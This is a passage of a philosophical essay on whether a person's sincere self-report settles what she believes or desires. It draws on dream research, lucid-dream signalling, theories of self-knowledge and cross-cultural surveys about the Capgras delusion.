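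Part of the defender's view survives on Fodor and Chihara's account. Waking reports have a special place in the evidence about dreams, even if no definition gives it to them, because a good explanation of that evidence has to explain, above all, why people tell dreams. If nobody had ever told one, no one would have had a reason to connect REM sleep, a phase in which the eyes move, with anything like dreaming. This is weaker than what Malcolm wanted, because reports can be indispensable as a body of evidence even if some of them are wrong, just as astronomers need observations but discard bad ones.

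### Dreams outside REM sleep

For a while, many researchers trusted eye movements more than some people's own accounts of whether they dreamt. Goodenough, Shapiro and colleagues (1959) compared habitual dreamers with people who regarded themselves as non-dreamers, and woke both groups during REM and non-REM sleep. They concluded that the groups dreamt equally often and differed only in how well they recalled their dreams. They thought their data were consistent with a dream in every period of eye movements.

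Malcolm could have accepted part of this. "I never dream" is a generalisation about thousands of nights, so a single dream reported to an experimenter refutes it by the criterion he favoured. But the claim that a person dreams in every REM period, including those from which she wakes with nothing to tell, goes beyond anything that sleepers report. Malcolm would have called this a new concept of dreaming, whereas the researchers thought that people forget their dreams.

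The same study produced figures that fitted the theory badly. According to Montangero, the participants reported dreams after 34 per cent of awakenings outside REM sleep, and those who often remembered dreams reported them after 53 per cent. Dement and Kleitman had found 7 per cent. Goodenough and colleagues kept the theory by supposing, as Dement and Kleitman had, that these reports were memories of dreams from an earlier REM period.

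In 1962 the psychologist David Foulkes obtained dream reports from 54 per cent of awakenings outside REM sleep, after discarding about a quarter of the reports as possibly mere thinking. He woke people earlier and earlier, looking for the point at which the dreams stopped, but never found it. Montangero arranged a published list of 21 experiments by date. The average rate of dream reports outside REM sleep was 4.5 per cent in the studies by the theory's proponents, 38 per cent in the studies from the 1960s, and 67 per cent in those from 1979 to the end of the century.

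Most sleep physiologists held on to the theory until about 2000, but researchers now accept the reports of dreaming in other stages of sleep and regard eye movements as an imperfect sign of dreaming. They eventually counted the disagreement between the measure and the reports against the measure, as the calibration half of premise 3 requires. But this took forty years, and for much of that time they had counted it against the sleepers' memories.

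Evidence from brain injuries also separated dreaming from REM sleep. Sutton describes how the neuropsychologist Mark Solms collected information about the dreams of 361 patients and controls. Two groups with damage to the forebrain said they had stopped dreaming, although they still had ordinary REM sleep. Solms accepted these patients' reports, whereas Goodenough and colleagues had attributed their non-dreamers' reports to poor recall. One way to find out whether such patients dream and forget is to wake them during REM sleep and ask what was going through their minds.

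The failure of the REM theory supports Malcolm's claim that physiological measures depend on reports. But it counts against his charge that the researchers had changed the subject. If they had used "dreaming" to mean REM sleep, a dream outside REM sleep would have been a contradiction in terms, and Foulkes's results could not have shown them wrong. Malcolm's charge was fair against some of them, who did drift into this usage. Dement's 1960 paper on "dream deprivation" described depriving people of REM sleep, and some professors taught that infants dream for fifteen hours a day, because infants spend about that long in a state similar to REM sleep.

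The changing figures raise a different problem for the idea that a waking report settles whether someone was dreaming. Suppose a sleeper wakes and says that she was thinking vaguely about her tax return. Even if her report is sincere, it leaves open whether she was dreaming. Dement and Kleitman would probably have said no, and a later experimenter might have said yes. They may agree about what went through her mind and differ only over how broadly to use the word "dream".

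### Signals from lucid dreamers

Malcolm began his book by trying to prove that the sentence "I am asleep" cannot express a judgement. If a sleeper mumbles these words without being aware of it, she asserts nothing. If she is aware of saying them, she is awake, and what she says is false. He inferred that a sleeper cannot communicate with people who are awake. Since he did not think anyone could judge what she could not communicate, he also inferred that nobody makes judgements while asleep. His argument ruled out the most obvious way to check a dream report, questioning the dreamer during the dream.

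In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows she is dreaming and can sometimes decide what to do. Most of her muscles are slack in REM sleep, but her eyes can move, so she can signal with them. In 1975 the British psychologist Keith Hearne recorded a practised lucid dreamer, Alan Worsley, making a prearranged series of left and right eye movements while other recordings showed he was in REM sleep. Stephen LaBerge and colleagues at Stanford University reported similar signals from several people in 1981.

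In a study published in 2021, Karen Konkoly and colleagues in four countries asked people questions during lucid dreams. One dreamer, asked to subtract six from eight, answered by moving his eyes from left to right twice. Of 158 attempts, about 18 per cent produced a correct answer, 3 per cent a wrong one and 60 per cent no response. The remaining responses were ambiguous. Correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by almost six to one, which is hard to explain by chance.

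Malcolm said that a sleeper who hears thunder and later tells a dream with thunder in it was not sound asleep, because she was to some extent aware of her surroundings. He could say the same of anyone who hears a question and replies to it, and add that researchers who rely on brain recordings to show that she was asleep have introduced a new concept of sleep. But the lucid dreamers lay with their eyes closed and said afterwards that they had been asleep and dreaming. If their signals alone prove that they were not sound asleep, then "sound asleep" means little more than "unable to communicate", and it becomes trivial that nobody communicates while sound asleep. It would also be strange for Malcolm to set aside what people say on waking, since he took such reports as the criterion for having dreamed.

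Malcolm also thought that dreams could not be experiences during sleep because experience implies consciousness and sleep implies the lack of it. The philosopher David Rosenthal has since distinguished between a creature's being conscious, which means being awake and responsive to its surroundings, and a mental state's being conscious, as a vivid image is. With this distinction, there is no contradiction in saying that an unresponsive sleeper is having a conscious experience. The distinction does not show that such a person could communicate, so Malcolm's critics need the eye signals to show that.

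A signal is itself a kind of report, which the dreamer makes during the dream instead of afterwards, so the experiments did not overrule anyone's self-report. But two reports of the same dream can disagree. Suppose a sleeper makes the agreed signal, sleeps for another hour, and then sincerely says that she had no dreams. We would naturally conclude that she had forgotten one, but Malcolm's criterion rules out that conclusion.

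### From dreams to beliefs and desires

A defender of premise 2 can accept that conclusion, because the premise covers only a speaker's present attitudes. A dream report is about the past, and the speaker may forget things between the dream and the report. When Ana says she believes the bridge is safe, there is no such interval. A report of what she believed last month would be more like a dream report.

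Putnam's point does not depend on the passage of time. If a new test for a disease can correct old diagnoses without changing what the disease's name means, a defender of premise 4 has to explain why belief and desire are different. She could say that the name of a disease stands for whatever causes the symptoms, whereas "belief" does not stand for a hidden cause of what people say. Dispositionalists might agree, but representationalists would not.

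Sleep researchers had to believe most sleepers most of the time to link eye movements with dreams. But they could reasonably doubt a particular sleeper who said she had not dreamt, because they knew how such a report might be wrong. Dreams fade quickly after waking, and people recall more of them if someone wakes them promptly and asks. Ana's psychologist, however, cannot explain how any of the eleven drivers whom her device contradicts came to be wrong about what they believe now. It is easier to see how someone might be wrong about a present desire. Katherine, for instance, might have enjoyed imagining a newborn without wanting another child.

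## Why a speaker's word carries authority about her own attitudes

The psychologist cannot explain the eleven drivers' supposed mistakes, which is a reason to hesitate before contradicting them. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a sincere self-report is the criterion for a present belief or desire, so its defenders need to explain why Ana's word should settle what she believes or wants.

Ana normally has no evidence to offer about her belief, while her friends can point to her detours, so better evidence cannot explain why her word carries authority. In *First Person Authority* (1984), Davidson observed that claims made without evidence are not in general more likely to be correct than claims made with it. He complained that other philosophers had mostly restated the puzzle. They pointed out that people watch others to learn what they believe but need not watch themselves, which is the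 fact that needs explaining. Calling Ana's word the criterion, without further explanation, also just restates the puzzle.

Philosophers have traced a speaker's authority about her own attitudes to how people voice their attitudes, how they make up their minds, what it is to have an attitude, what hearers must assume to understand anyone, or a mechanism in the brain. These explanations differ in whether they cover desires as well as beliefs, and in whether experimental evidence could still outweigh the speaker's word.

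### Voicing an attitude

A small child who wants a toy reaches for it and whines, and later learns to say "I want it". Wittgenstein suggested something similar about pain in *Philosophical Investigations*. A child who hurts himself cries, and adults teach him words that replace the crying without describing anything. If Ana's "I want to move abroad" works this way, asking her how she knows makes no more sense than asking the child what justifies her whining.

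On the simplest version of this view, such statements are no more true or false than a wince, so no experiment could show Ana's statement to be false. But a defender of premise 2 cannot adopt this version, because premise 1 says that attributions are true or false, whether Ana or her brother makes them. Ana can also say "If I want to move abroad, I ought to learn Portuguese" without expressing any desire, so the words "I want" must do more than replace the act of reaching for something.

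Dorit Bar-On keeps the comparison with winces but accepts that self-ascriptions are true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with someone who exclaims "I'm so happy!" The speaker's words come directly from her happiness, not from a prior judgment that she is happy, and she has no evidence to cite. So it would ordinarily be out of place to ask whether what she feels is really happiness. Hearers presume that she is right because she is expressing the state she names, which nobody else can do for her.

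This account suits desires well, since children reach and whine for what they want long before they can talk. It also covers beliefs, because "I believe that the bridge is safe" can voice the same belief as "The bridge is safe". But it supports only a presumption that a speaker has the attitude she reports. Bar-On writes that self-ascriptions, "when true", have their grounds in the states they report, which allows that some are false. Suppose that everyone in Ana's family has always talked of leaving the country, and a psychologist finds that Ana says she wants to go mainly when her relatives are present, in her mother's phrases. Her words may then come from habit. If they do, she might still want to leave, but her saying so would no longer be a reason to presume that she does.

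People seem to keep their authority even when they are not being spontaneous, which is a difficulty for Bar-On's explanation. Katherine worked out from her pleasure at an imagined newborn that she wanted a second child, so her statement did not come directly from the desire. Davidson noted that people sometimes rely on evidence about themselves, and that even then their word carries special weight. Bar-On's defenders could reply that Katherine has less authority than someone who blurts out that she is thirsty. This seems right, since a friend could sensibly ask Katherine whether she had only enjoyed the daydream. But the reply leaves the authority of considered statements such as Ana's largely unexplained.

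Critics also doubt that an outburst can amount to knowledge. A dog moans because it is in pain, but few people would say it knows that it is. Lucy Campbell answers that knowing you want water means being able to respond rationally to the desire, by pouring a glass, taking a route past a drinking fountain or saying "I want some water". Speech is then only one way of exercising this ability. Ana says she wants to move but does nothing else that the desire would make sensible, so on Campbell's account her friends have some reason to wonder whether she has the desire.

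### Answering by looking at the world

Evans noticed that a person can answer a question about her own belief by considering the world, a procedure Robert Gordon called the "ascent routine." Even a child could learn it. When Ana is asked whether she believes the bridge is safe, she considers whether it is safe, and if she concludes that it is, she says, "I believe that the bridge is safe."

It may seem odd that a method which ignores the mind should be so good at finding out what is in it. Alex Byrne explains its success by treating it as a piece of reasoning:

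1. The bridge is safe.
2. Therefore I believe that the bridge is safe.

Suppose Ana reasons from "The bridge is safe" to "I believe that the bridge is safe". The bridge's safety is no evidence of what she believes, but Byrne points out that nobody reasons from a premise she does not believe. If Ana reasons this way at all, she believes the premise, so her conclusion is true even if the bridge is unsafe or she has no good grounds for thinking it safe. Nobody else can use the method on her. Her brother would often be wrong if he reasoned from "The bridge is safe" to "Ana believes that it is".

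Matthew Boyle objects that the step would not look reasonable to the person who takes it, since she can see that the first line does not support the second. Richard Moran has an answer. He thinks that a person who considers whether the bridge is safe is making up her mind, and so settling what she believes rather than inferring it. On his view, she could not think rationally unless she had a right to assume that her beliefs follow her reasons, and this right entitles her to answer a question about herself by answering one about the bridge. Boyle has a similar view. In a passage quoted in *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing*, he writes that we treat people as "in some sense in charge of what they believe", and not merely as well informed about it. Lucy O'Brien thinks that Moran asks too much of ordinary speakers. She argues that they would have to recognise that their reasons for expecting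 a war are also evidence that they expect one, and few people have thought about this.

A more serious problem for premise 2 is that making up one's mind is an event, whereas a belief lasts and has many effects. Christopher Peacocke calls judging the fundamental way to form a belief. Someone who judges that it is snowing has a reason to think that she will put on boots before going out, if she wants dry feet. But this reason can mislead. Ana may judge at her kitchen table that the bridge is safe, yet the judgement may not influence her when she is in the car. An experiment could show that this happens, but it would show that she lacks the belief only if judging is not enough for believing. Byrne's reasoning assumes that judging is enough.

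Marcus and Schwenkler, in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, describe a man for whom the method seems to fail completely. He spent much of his childhood in fear of his father, and deep down he believes it was an unhappy one. He is so ashamed of this that he has avoided thinking about it for years. When he asks himself whether he had a happy childhood, he tells himself that he did. If such a man is possible, a sincere answer to a question about the world can conceal a belief.

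One could reply that the man in the example does not have the hidden belief. In *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, Marcus argues that anyone who believes something knows that she believes it, because she can honestly assert it. By that standard, a man who cannot honestly say that his childhood was unhappy does not believe that it was. But most people who heard that he avoids films about miserable children, and changes the subject whenever anyone asks about his own youth, would probably say that some part of him knows it was unhappy.

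### Making it true by saying so

A chess player resigns by saying "I resign". Some philosophers think that sincerely ascribing an attitude to oneself similarly helps to make the ascription true. Coliva (2004), in *Self-knowledge (But not: "Know Thyself")*, states a thesis they share. If someone has an attitude, she is in a position to judge that she has it, and if she judges that she has it, she does. They hold that this is true because of what attitudes are, and that nobody needs to observe people to confirm it.

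Premise 2 depends on the second half of the thesis, which rules out Ana judging that she believes the bridge is safe when she does not believe it. The first half rules out hidden attitudes, such as a belief that the bridge is dangerous which Ana would deny having. One can accept one half without the other. Baumann, for example, argues that a person can believe something without believing that she does, but that she cannot be wrong when she believes that she believes it. Marcus's argument is instead about hidden beliefs.

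Coliva reaches the thesis by elimination, following Crispin Wright and Paul Boghossian. People find things out by observation or by inference. Self-knowledge cannot always come from inference, because an inference about oneself needs premises about oneself. Jane Austen's Emma infers that she loves Mr Knightley from her dread that he might return Harriet's affection, but she must already know about the dread. Coliva also rejects observation, because it would require an inner eye directed at objects that nobody else could see, and a language for such objects would have no standard of correct use. She concludes that self-knowledge is based on nothing and is not really an achievement. She admits that this conclusion is a last resort that nobody would find attractive at first.

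Other members of this school put more weight on commitment. For Akeel Bilgrami, a belief is a commitment in the sense that a person who fails to live up to it is prepared to criticise herself and try to do better. Victoria McGeer thinks that someone who says "I want to go to the beach" commits herself to acting accordingly, for instance by going when she has the chance. People can predict their own behaviour well because they can make their predictions come true.

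On these proposals, Ana's statement could still be true despite her detours, because a person can break a commitment and still have it, as an unfaithful spouse is still married. The proposals also suggest a way to test her statement. Suppose a friend shows Ana a record of her drives. If she says that her behaviour is silly and that she will take the bridge tomorrow, she treats the belief as something to live up to. If she shrugs and sees nothing to explain, then by Bilgrami's standard it is doubtful that she has the commitment. This second result would count against her sincere word while keeping the standard that gives it authority.

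Coliva limits her thesis in a different way, applying it only to attitudes that are commitments. A commitment results from a person's own judgement, and she has to answer for it. Other attitudes are mere dispositions, which we ascribe to make sense of what someone does and which she may be unaware of. A dog that stares at the fridge at lunchtime has dispositions of this kind, and so does a patient with unconscious wishes. On Coliva's view, Ana could be committed to the bridge's being safe while also being disposed to act as if it were not, and her friends would be right about the disposition.

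This protects premise 2 but weakens the defender's charge that experimenters who go by conduct use "belief" for something new. If dogs have beliefs, the everyday word already covers dispositions, and Coliva herself finds it natural to say that the dog and her father both want lunch. Premise 2 would then be true of only some of the states that people call beliefs, and a researcher who studied the others would not have changed the subject.

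Even for commitments, the thesis needs exceptions. The speaker must be sincere and understand the words she uses. The case of Kate, who takes her therapist's word that she distrusts her mother, suggests that the speaker must also have reached her own answer. The hardest exception is self-deception. Coliva describes a jealous wife who sincerely says she believes her husband is faithful, but who searches his belongings and constantly questions him. Coliva grants that we may conclude the wife believes he is unfaithful, but replies that self-deception cannot be the norm. If someone's conduct regularly went against what she said about her own mind, we would doubt that she understood words like "believe" well enough to deceive herself with them.

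That reply explains why most self-ascriptions must be true, but premise 2, read strictly, covers all of them. The exceptions also threaten to make the thesis empty. If "self-deceived" means only "wrong about her own attitudes", the thesis says that people are right about their attitudes except when they are wrong. To avoid this, its defenders need some other way to recognise self-deception, such as noticing that the wife would lose a great deal if her suspicions proved correct. A psychologist could then look for the same kind of evidence and use it to set aside a sincere report.

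Constitutive theorists could deny that the jealous wife is an exception by saying that she is committed to the claim that her husband is faithful and merely disposed to behave as though he were not. Their thesis would then need no clause for exceptions, but it would face a difficulty that Wright raised about claims of infallibility. He argued that a person applies a concept only if she could apply it wrongly. If whatever the wife sincerely says about her commitments is correct, it is hard to see what she has got right.

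### What a hearer has to assume

Davidson explains this authority by comparing the speaker with her hearer. Suppose that Ana says "The bridge is safe" to a stranger. Davidson assumes that both of them know that she holds this sentence true and that she knows what it means. It follows that Ana knows what she believes. The stranger may still not know, because he may not have understood her. He must work out what she means from clues such as her other remarks, her actions and where she comes from. Ana does not interpret herself in that way. If asked what her words meant, she could hardly do better than to say that "The bridge is safe" is true if and only if the bridge is safe.

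But Ana might be mistaken about what her own words mean. To show why hearers must presume that speakers generally know what they mean, Davidson imagines two people with unrelated languages who have to learn to communicate. The speaker can only apply her sounds consistently to things she thinks the listener can see. The listener's only evidence is the pattern of sounds and the events around them. Since nobody else speaks this makeshift language, the speaker has no established usage to violate. The listener may fail to understand her, but if he succeeds, he cannot suppose that she is generally wrong about what she means. Davidson concludes that interpretation itself requires the presumption.

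The obvious objection is that Davidson assumes the most important thing. Ana's friends understand the sentence "The bridge is safe" and wonder whether she believes it, but his argument begins by granting that she holds it true. He could fairly reply that he grants the hearer the same knowledge and the speaker still turns out to have an advantage. But that advantage is in understanding what her words mean. It would explain why Ana is better placed than a foreigner to know what she believes, but it explains much less about why she is better placed than her brother, who has spoken the same language with her since childhood.

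The argument fits desires less well than beliefs. Davidson says that authority extends to desire, but he concentrates on belief because he thinks authority over other attitudes nearly always rests partly on a belief. Applying the argument to desire would mean assuming that Ana knows she wants the sentence "I will live abroad" to be true. She would then know what she wants because she understands the sentence. But someone in Katherine's position understands "I will have another child" and does not know whether she wants it to be true, so assuming that she knows would take for granted what she was trying to find out.

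Davidson denied that self-ascriptions are incorrigible. He regarded attitudes as dispositions that show themselves in various ways over time, so he thought other people's evidence could overturn what someone says about herself. Yet he thought a person keeps her special authority about her own attitudes even after others have proved her wrong. An eyewitness, by contrast, loses his credibility once he is known to have bad eyesight.

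His argument limits what an experiment could show. A psychologist might find that Ana is wrong about the bridge, or that a few dozen drivers are. But if the psychologist's device contradicted most drivers about most of their beliefs, then most likely she had misunderstood what they were saying or the device did not detect belief. This resembles the calibration half of premise 3, but it applies to reports taken together, so the psychologist need not count every disagreement as an error of the device.

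### A mechanism that can fail

David Armstrong held that self-knowledge comes from a scanning process in the brain. When Ana believes that the bridge is safe, her brain is in a state that causes a second state, her belief that she has the first belief. Other defenders of such mechanisms, including Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, suggest that the process copies the content of the first state into the second, which would help explain why people so rarely mistake one belief for another. On this view, Ana alone has authority about her beliefs because her scanner is reliable and no one else's is connected to her brain. Armstrong accepted that we only happen to be made this way, and that in principle someone could have a scanner connected to another person's mind.

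A scanner could detect desires as easily as beliefs. Like any mechanism, it could also break down, so people could be wrong about either. An experiment that revealed a breakdown would correct the speaker, just as an eye test corrects someone who says her vision is fine.

Drawing on a view of this kind, D. H. Mellor proposed in the late 1970s that when someone sincerely assents to a statement, her assent shows that she believes that she believes it. Ana's yes is about the bridge, but the state of mind behind it is a belief about her own belief. Her belief about the bridge, together with her desires, shows in what she does. Assent and belief usually go together, but Ana might sincerely say that the bridge is safe without believing it, or believe it without being ready to say so. On this view, the detours her friends point to are better evidence of her belief about the bridge than her answer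 is.

Marcus and Schwenkler's examples create a difficulty for Mellor, although they are not directed at him. In one, a skilled therapist tells the man with the unhappy childhood that he really believes it was unhappy, and he accepts the diagnosis. He now believes that he has this belief, but he still cannot honestly say "My childhood was unhappy", because the therapist has told him only about his state of mind, not about his childhood. Marcus and Schwenkler compare two people who believe that there is an elephant in the bath. Zoe acts on her belief and telephones the zookeeper. Silas realises that he is deluded, so he acts on the fact that he has the belief and telephones his psychiatrist. The patient is like Silas, and only someone like Zoe can honestly assert what she believes.

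Mellor could exclude the patient by replying that he meant only beliefs produced by the brain's own mechanism, not those picked up from a therapist. But this wouldn't explain why a belief about one's own mind, however it arose, should lead anyone to make a claim about a childhood or a bridge. Baumann raises a different objection to Mellor. If nobody can be wrong in believing that she believes something, then Ana's assent guarantees that she has the belief, even if assent is what Mellor says it is. Baumann's argument starts from the Moorean absurdity of asserting something while denying that one believes it.

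Sydney Shoemaker objected to all accounts that liken self-knowledge to perception. If we knew our own minds through an inner scanner, a perfectly rational person could lack the scanner and be "self-blind", just as a rational person can be blind. Shoemaker thought this impossible. He argued that a self-blind woman would observe herself taking aspirin without grasping that she was in pain. She also could not tell anyone what she believed, and so could not cooperate with others. He held that no rational person would be in this position. Amy Kind replies that Shoemaker has shown at most that rational people always have self-knowledge, not how they get it, and that they may get it from a scanner that every rational creature has.

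Coliva also objects that researchers have no independent way to test the scanner's reliability on attitudes such as the hope for peace in the Middle East. They would have to identify the hope without relying on what the person says about it, and then see whether her report matched. They could identify pain this way, by looking for injuries and groans, but no behaviour is peculiar to this hope. They could pick out the brain state that goes with it only by asking people what they hope for, so they would have to presuppose the reliability they set out to test.

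This repeats the calibration half of premise 3, with an exception for pain. It has some force for attitudes as remote from action as the hope for peace. But even then, a researcher can look at what a person reads, how he votes, which news cheers him and whether he gives money, and ask what would best explain the whole pattern, as Fodor and Chihara suggested. Other explanations will always be possible, as they are for most scientific theories. Ana's attitudes are much closer to action. A belief about a bridge she could use every day has many effects besides her saying that she has it.

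Some philosophers and psychologists think people infer their own attitudes. Gilbert Ryle held that each of us knows herself better than others do mainly because she is always there to watch, and Peter Carruthers holds that people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use on others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that children acquire a theory of the mind at about three or four and apply it to themselves so quickly that they seem to see their attitudes directly. Coliva objects that a girl walking to the fridge could not tell from her behaviour alone that she wants ice cream, since she might be going there because the dog is barking for its supper. She would have to know some of her other attitudes first. Carruthers can partly answer this objection, because on his view people also draw on their feelings and inner speech, which they know without interpretation. If any of these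 theories is correct, a speaker's authority about her attitudes is a matter of degree, and someone who knows her well could sometimes have more authority than she does.

### Authority over desires

The authority that comes from making up one's mind covers beliefs better than desires, because people can want what they judge bad and fail to want what they judge good. Byrne nevertheless applies his account to every kind of mental state.

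Coliva's thesis covers desires, but only those that result from a judgement. On her view, someone wants peace in the Middle East, in the relevant sense, because she has judged that it would be beneficial. This fits some desires. If Ana has compared salaries and schools and concluded that she will be better off in Lisbon, she states that conclusion when she says "I want to move abroad", and it would be strange for a psychologist to tell her that she had not reached it. But she may instead mean that she longs to go. She did not decide to have that longing, and she may have to discover it as Katherine did, by imagining the move and noticing how she feels. Other people can infer it from the way her face changes when she talks about Lisbon, although she usually has more evidence.

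If "I want it" acquires its sense by taking over from a child's reaching, then the words have less support when the speaker never tries to get the thing. The comparison with reaching may therefore not give a speaker more authority over longings like Ana's than over her beliefs, though it seems to at first. The expressive account may be less helpful to Ana than to a thirsty person who says she wants water and drinks it when someone hands her a glass.

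Speakers probably have least authority over how strong their desires are. Ana may be right that she wants both to live abroad and to stay near her parents, but wrong about which she wants more. She cannot settle that by thinking about Lisbon, and none of the five explanations gives her word much weight against what she does when she has to choose. But her claim that she wants to move at all is hard to refute by her conduct, because a stronger desire can always explain why she never acts on it. An experimenter would do better to test a claim about strength, such as "I want to move abroad more than anything", than to test whether the desire exists.

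### How much support premise 2 receives

Read strictly, premise 2 says that a sincere self-report always settles what a person now believes or wants. The simplest version of the expressive account would make her report impossible to refute, but only by denying that it is true or false. The constitutive thesis supports the strict reading only if it has no exceptions, even for self-deception. Its defenders must then redescribe the jealous wife as believing what she professes and merely behaving as though she did not. Even then, the thesis applies only to attitudes that people form by judging. Baumann's argument, if it succeeds, would establish the strict reading for beliefs about one's own beliefs but would not address desires. Transparency supports the strict reading for what a person judges at the moment she answers, but not for what she believes, unless judging is all there is to believing.

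Bar-On, Davidson and the defenders of detection support only a presumption in the speaker's favour, and they would give it up in a particular case for different reasons. Bar-On's followers would ask whether the words came from the attitude they name. Davidson would ask whether the rest of what the speaker says and does makes better sense if she is wrong this once. A defender of detection would look for a fault in the mechanism, and would drop the presumption altogether if people turned out to have a generally poor record, which Davidson thought impossible. A constitutive theorist who allows exceptions also supports only a presumption, since she would set a report aside if she found that the speaker had deceived herself.

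On all of these views, an experiment could overrule Ana without introducing a new concept of belief, because the grounds for trusting her word would also show when to stop trusting it. To overrule her, Ana's psychologist would need more than a device that reacts to photographs of the bridge. The psychologist would have to learn something about how Ana came to give her answer or how the answer fits with the rest of Ana's life.

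## Whether sincere words outrank conduct

If premise 2 is true, it should show in how people use the word "believe". People who hear Ana sincerely call the bridge safe, and then see her drive the long way round, should still say she believes it is safe. Philosophers often decide what people would say by asking themselves, but researchers have also put a similar case to several thousand people.

### The man who called his wife an impostor

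People with Capgras delusion, a rare disorder that can follow a brain injury, say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Most go on living with the supposed impostor, and they don't usually call the police or look for the missing person. Some philosophers have concluded that these patients do not believe what they say, because a belief would show in their actions and feelings. Gregory Currie suggested that they imagine it, and Andy Egan proposed that they have a different attitude, "bimagination", which mixes belief with imagination.

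Many philosophers assumed that ordinary people would also hesitate to call the delusion a belief. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, tested this assumption on 5,788 people in 22 countries, using 17 languages. Participants read about Don, who suffers a brain injury in a car accident after ten years of marriage to Katherine. He recovers almost completely, but starts telling his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version, he now refuses to eat with Katherine, go to the movies with her or share her bed. In the other, he still does all these things. Each participant read one version and had to choose whether Don believes or does not believe that Katherine is an impostor.

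The researchers excluded 234 people who had misunderstood the story. Of the rest, 91 per cent said that Don believed it when his conduct matched his words, and 80 per cent said so when it did not. Rose and colleagues concluded that people rank evidence about belief as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. On this view, conduct counts only if the person has asserted nothing or may not be sincere. They think this rule may be universal.

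Conduct clearly counts when nobody has said anything. In an example from *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, an observer expects Sally to look for her marble in a basket. If she looks in a box instead, he will probably decide he was wrong about what she believed.

The results varied from place to place. Don's conduct made a statistically significant difference in 16 of the 26 samples, though the difference was small in 14 of them. When Don went on living with Katherine as before, the share of people who ascribed the belief to him fell by 27 percentage points in Mongolia and by 34 in Guangzhou, China. In Iran, people who read that version were divided, and in Guangzhou the majority was small enough to be due to chance. Rose and colleagues point out that even in these places most people did not deny the belief, which they should have done if belief required matching conduct. But premise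 2, read strictly, implies that a sincere speaker's conduct should make no difference at all, and overall it made a difference of 11 points.

The researchers suggest that a minority, larger in some cultures than in others, does not rank words above conduct. Alternatively, nearly everyone may weigh both but give more weight to words. A choice between two answers cannot distinguish these explanations, because someone certain that Don has the belief and someone who only leans that way will tick the same box. Participants also could not answer that Don half believed it.

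The story may also have made people unusually willing to overlook what Don does. Rose and colleagues reply that anyone who blames the story must explain how it hides the influence of conduct. One possible explanation is that readers took Don's behaviour towards Katherine as another symptom of his brain injury. Ana is healthy, so they would have no such reason to overlook her detours. The researchers themselves recommended testing cases without delusions, such as religious belief and implicit racism.

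### Saying it once and saying it every day

The survey extended an earlier American study, whose results are more complicated. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) reports five online experiments. In the first, at least 90 per cent of participants in every group ascribed the delusional belief to Don, whatever he did.

In every version of the second experiment, Don went on living with Katherine as before, but the researchers varied how often he called her an impostor. When he said it only once, people tended to deny that he believed it, and they agreed that he believed she was his wife. When he said it every day, they agreed that he believed she was an impostor.

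A defender of premise 2 could answer that people doubted whether Don meant what he said. A man might tell his wife once that she is an impostor because he is angry or confused, but if he said it every day, he would presumably mean it. The researchers later asked 25 English speakers informally about a version of the story in which Don repeats his claim, and all of them thought he was probably sincere. The defence may therefore be right that people doubted him when he said it only once. But if they doubted him because he went on living with Katherine, his conduct had already influenced them before they considered his words.

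The third experiment is harder to reconcile with the premise. When Don called Katherine an impostor every day, the same participants agreed both that he thinks she is an impostor and that he thinks she is his wife. Don would presumably deny the second claim, and a strict defender of the premise would have to accept his denial. The participants did not, most likely because of the way he lives with her. Answers also depended on the verb. Participants who were asked what Don "believes" agreed that he believes Katherine is an impostor, but on average they neither clearly agreed nor clearly disagreed that he believes she is his wife. "Believe" may be tied more closely than "think" to what a person is prepared to say.

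In the fourth experiment, participants chose between "actually believes" and "just imagines", and 63 per cent still chose belief. But more than a third chose "just imagines", a description that the later survey did not offer.

In the last experiment, a man tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. Some participants read that the man had a psychiatric disorder, and others that he loved mystery novels. Both groups agreed more strongly that he believed the claim when he repeated it daily. Average agreement rose from 3.5 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale for the man with the disorder, but only from 3.4 to 4.3 for the mystery lover. That is barely above the neutral midpoint, perhaps because participants thought he was joking. Repetition counts as evidence of belief in healthy people, but by itself it did not convince participants that the mystery lover believed what he said.

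### Belief as a pattern

Ryle gave conduct a much larger role. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will readily say so and agree with others who say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) calls such beliefs "patterns of living". Curry's niece, for instance, freely tells her mother that she has done something wrong. This makes sense if she believes her mother loves her unconditionally, because the confession fits with how safe she feels with her mother and how much she tells her.

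If a belief is a pattern, a person may fit only part of it. Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that sometimes it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he compares such people to a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. Someone who wants to play games on it can call it stable, while someone who needs to print a dissertation can call it unstable. Someone describing it carefully would use neither word and would instead say when it crashes.

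His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than an equally good one from anyone else, and this affects her marking. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to change. Philosophers have given at least four other accounts of what she or someone like her believes.

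- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes what she professes.
- David Hunter would say that she believes what her conduct suggests, and is alienated from that belief.
- Darrell Rowbottom would say that her belief changes with her situation.
- Brie Gertler would probably say that she believes both that the races are equal and that they are not.

Only the first of these suits a defender of premise 2. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne calls it intellectualism and argues against it, though he recognises its appeal. Beliefs seem to be intelligent states, and one might think that only speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to produce them.

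Schwitzgebel rejects all four. He objects that Hunter's view leaves out the side Juliet would take in an argument, and that Rowbottom's leaves open what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He thinks that saying she has both beliefs adds only confusion to a full description of how she talks and acts. He holds that nobody can fully have two flatly contradictory beliefs, since each would require dispositions that the other excludes. The Americans who read about Don seem to have been less strict, because they readily said that he thought two incompatible things about Katherine.

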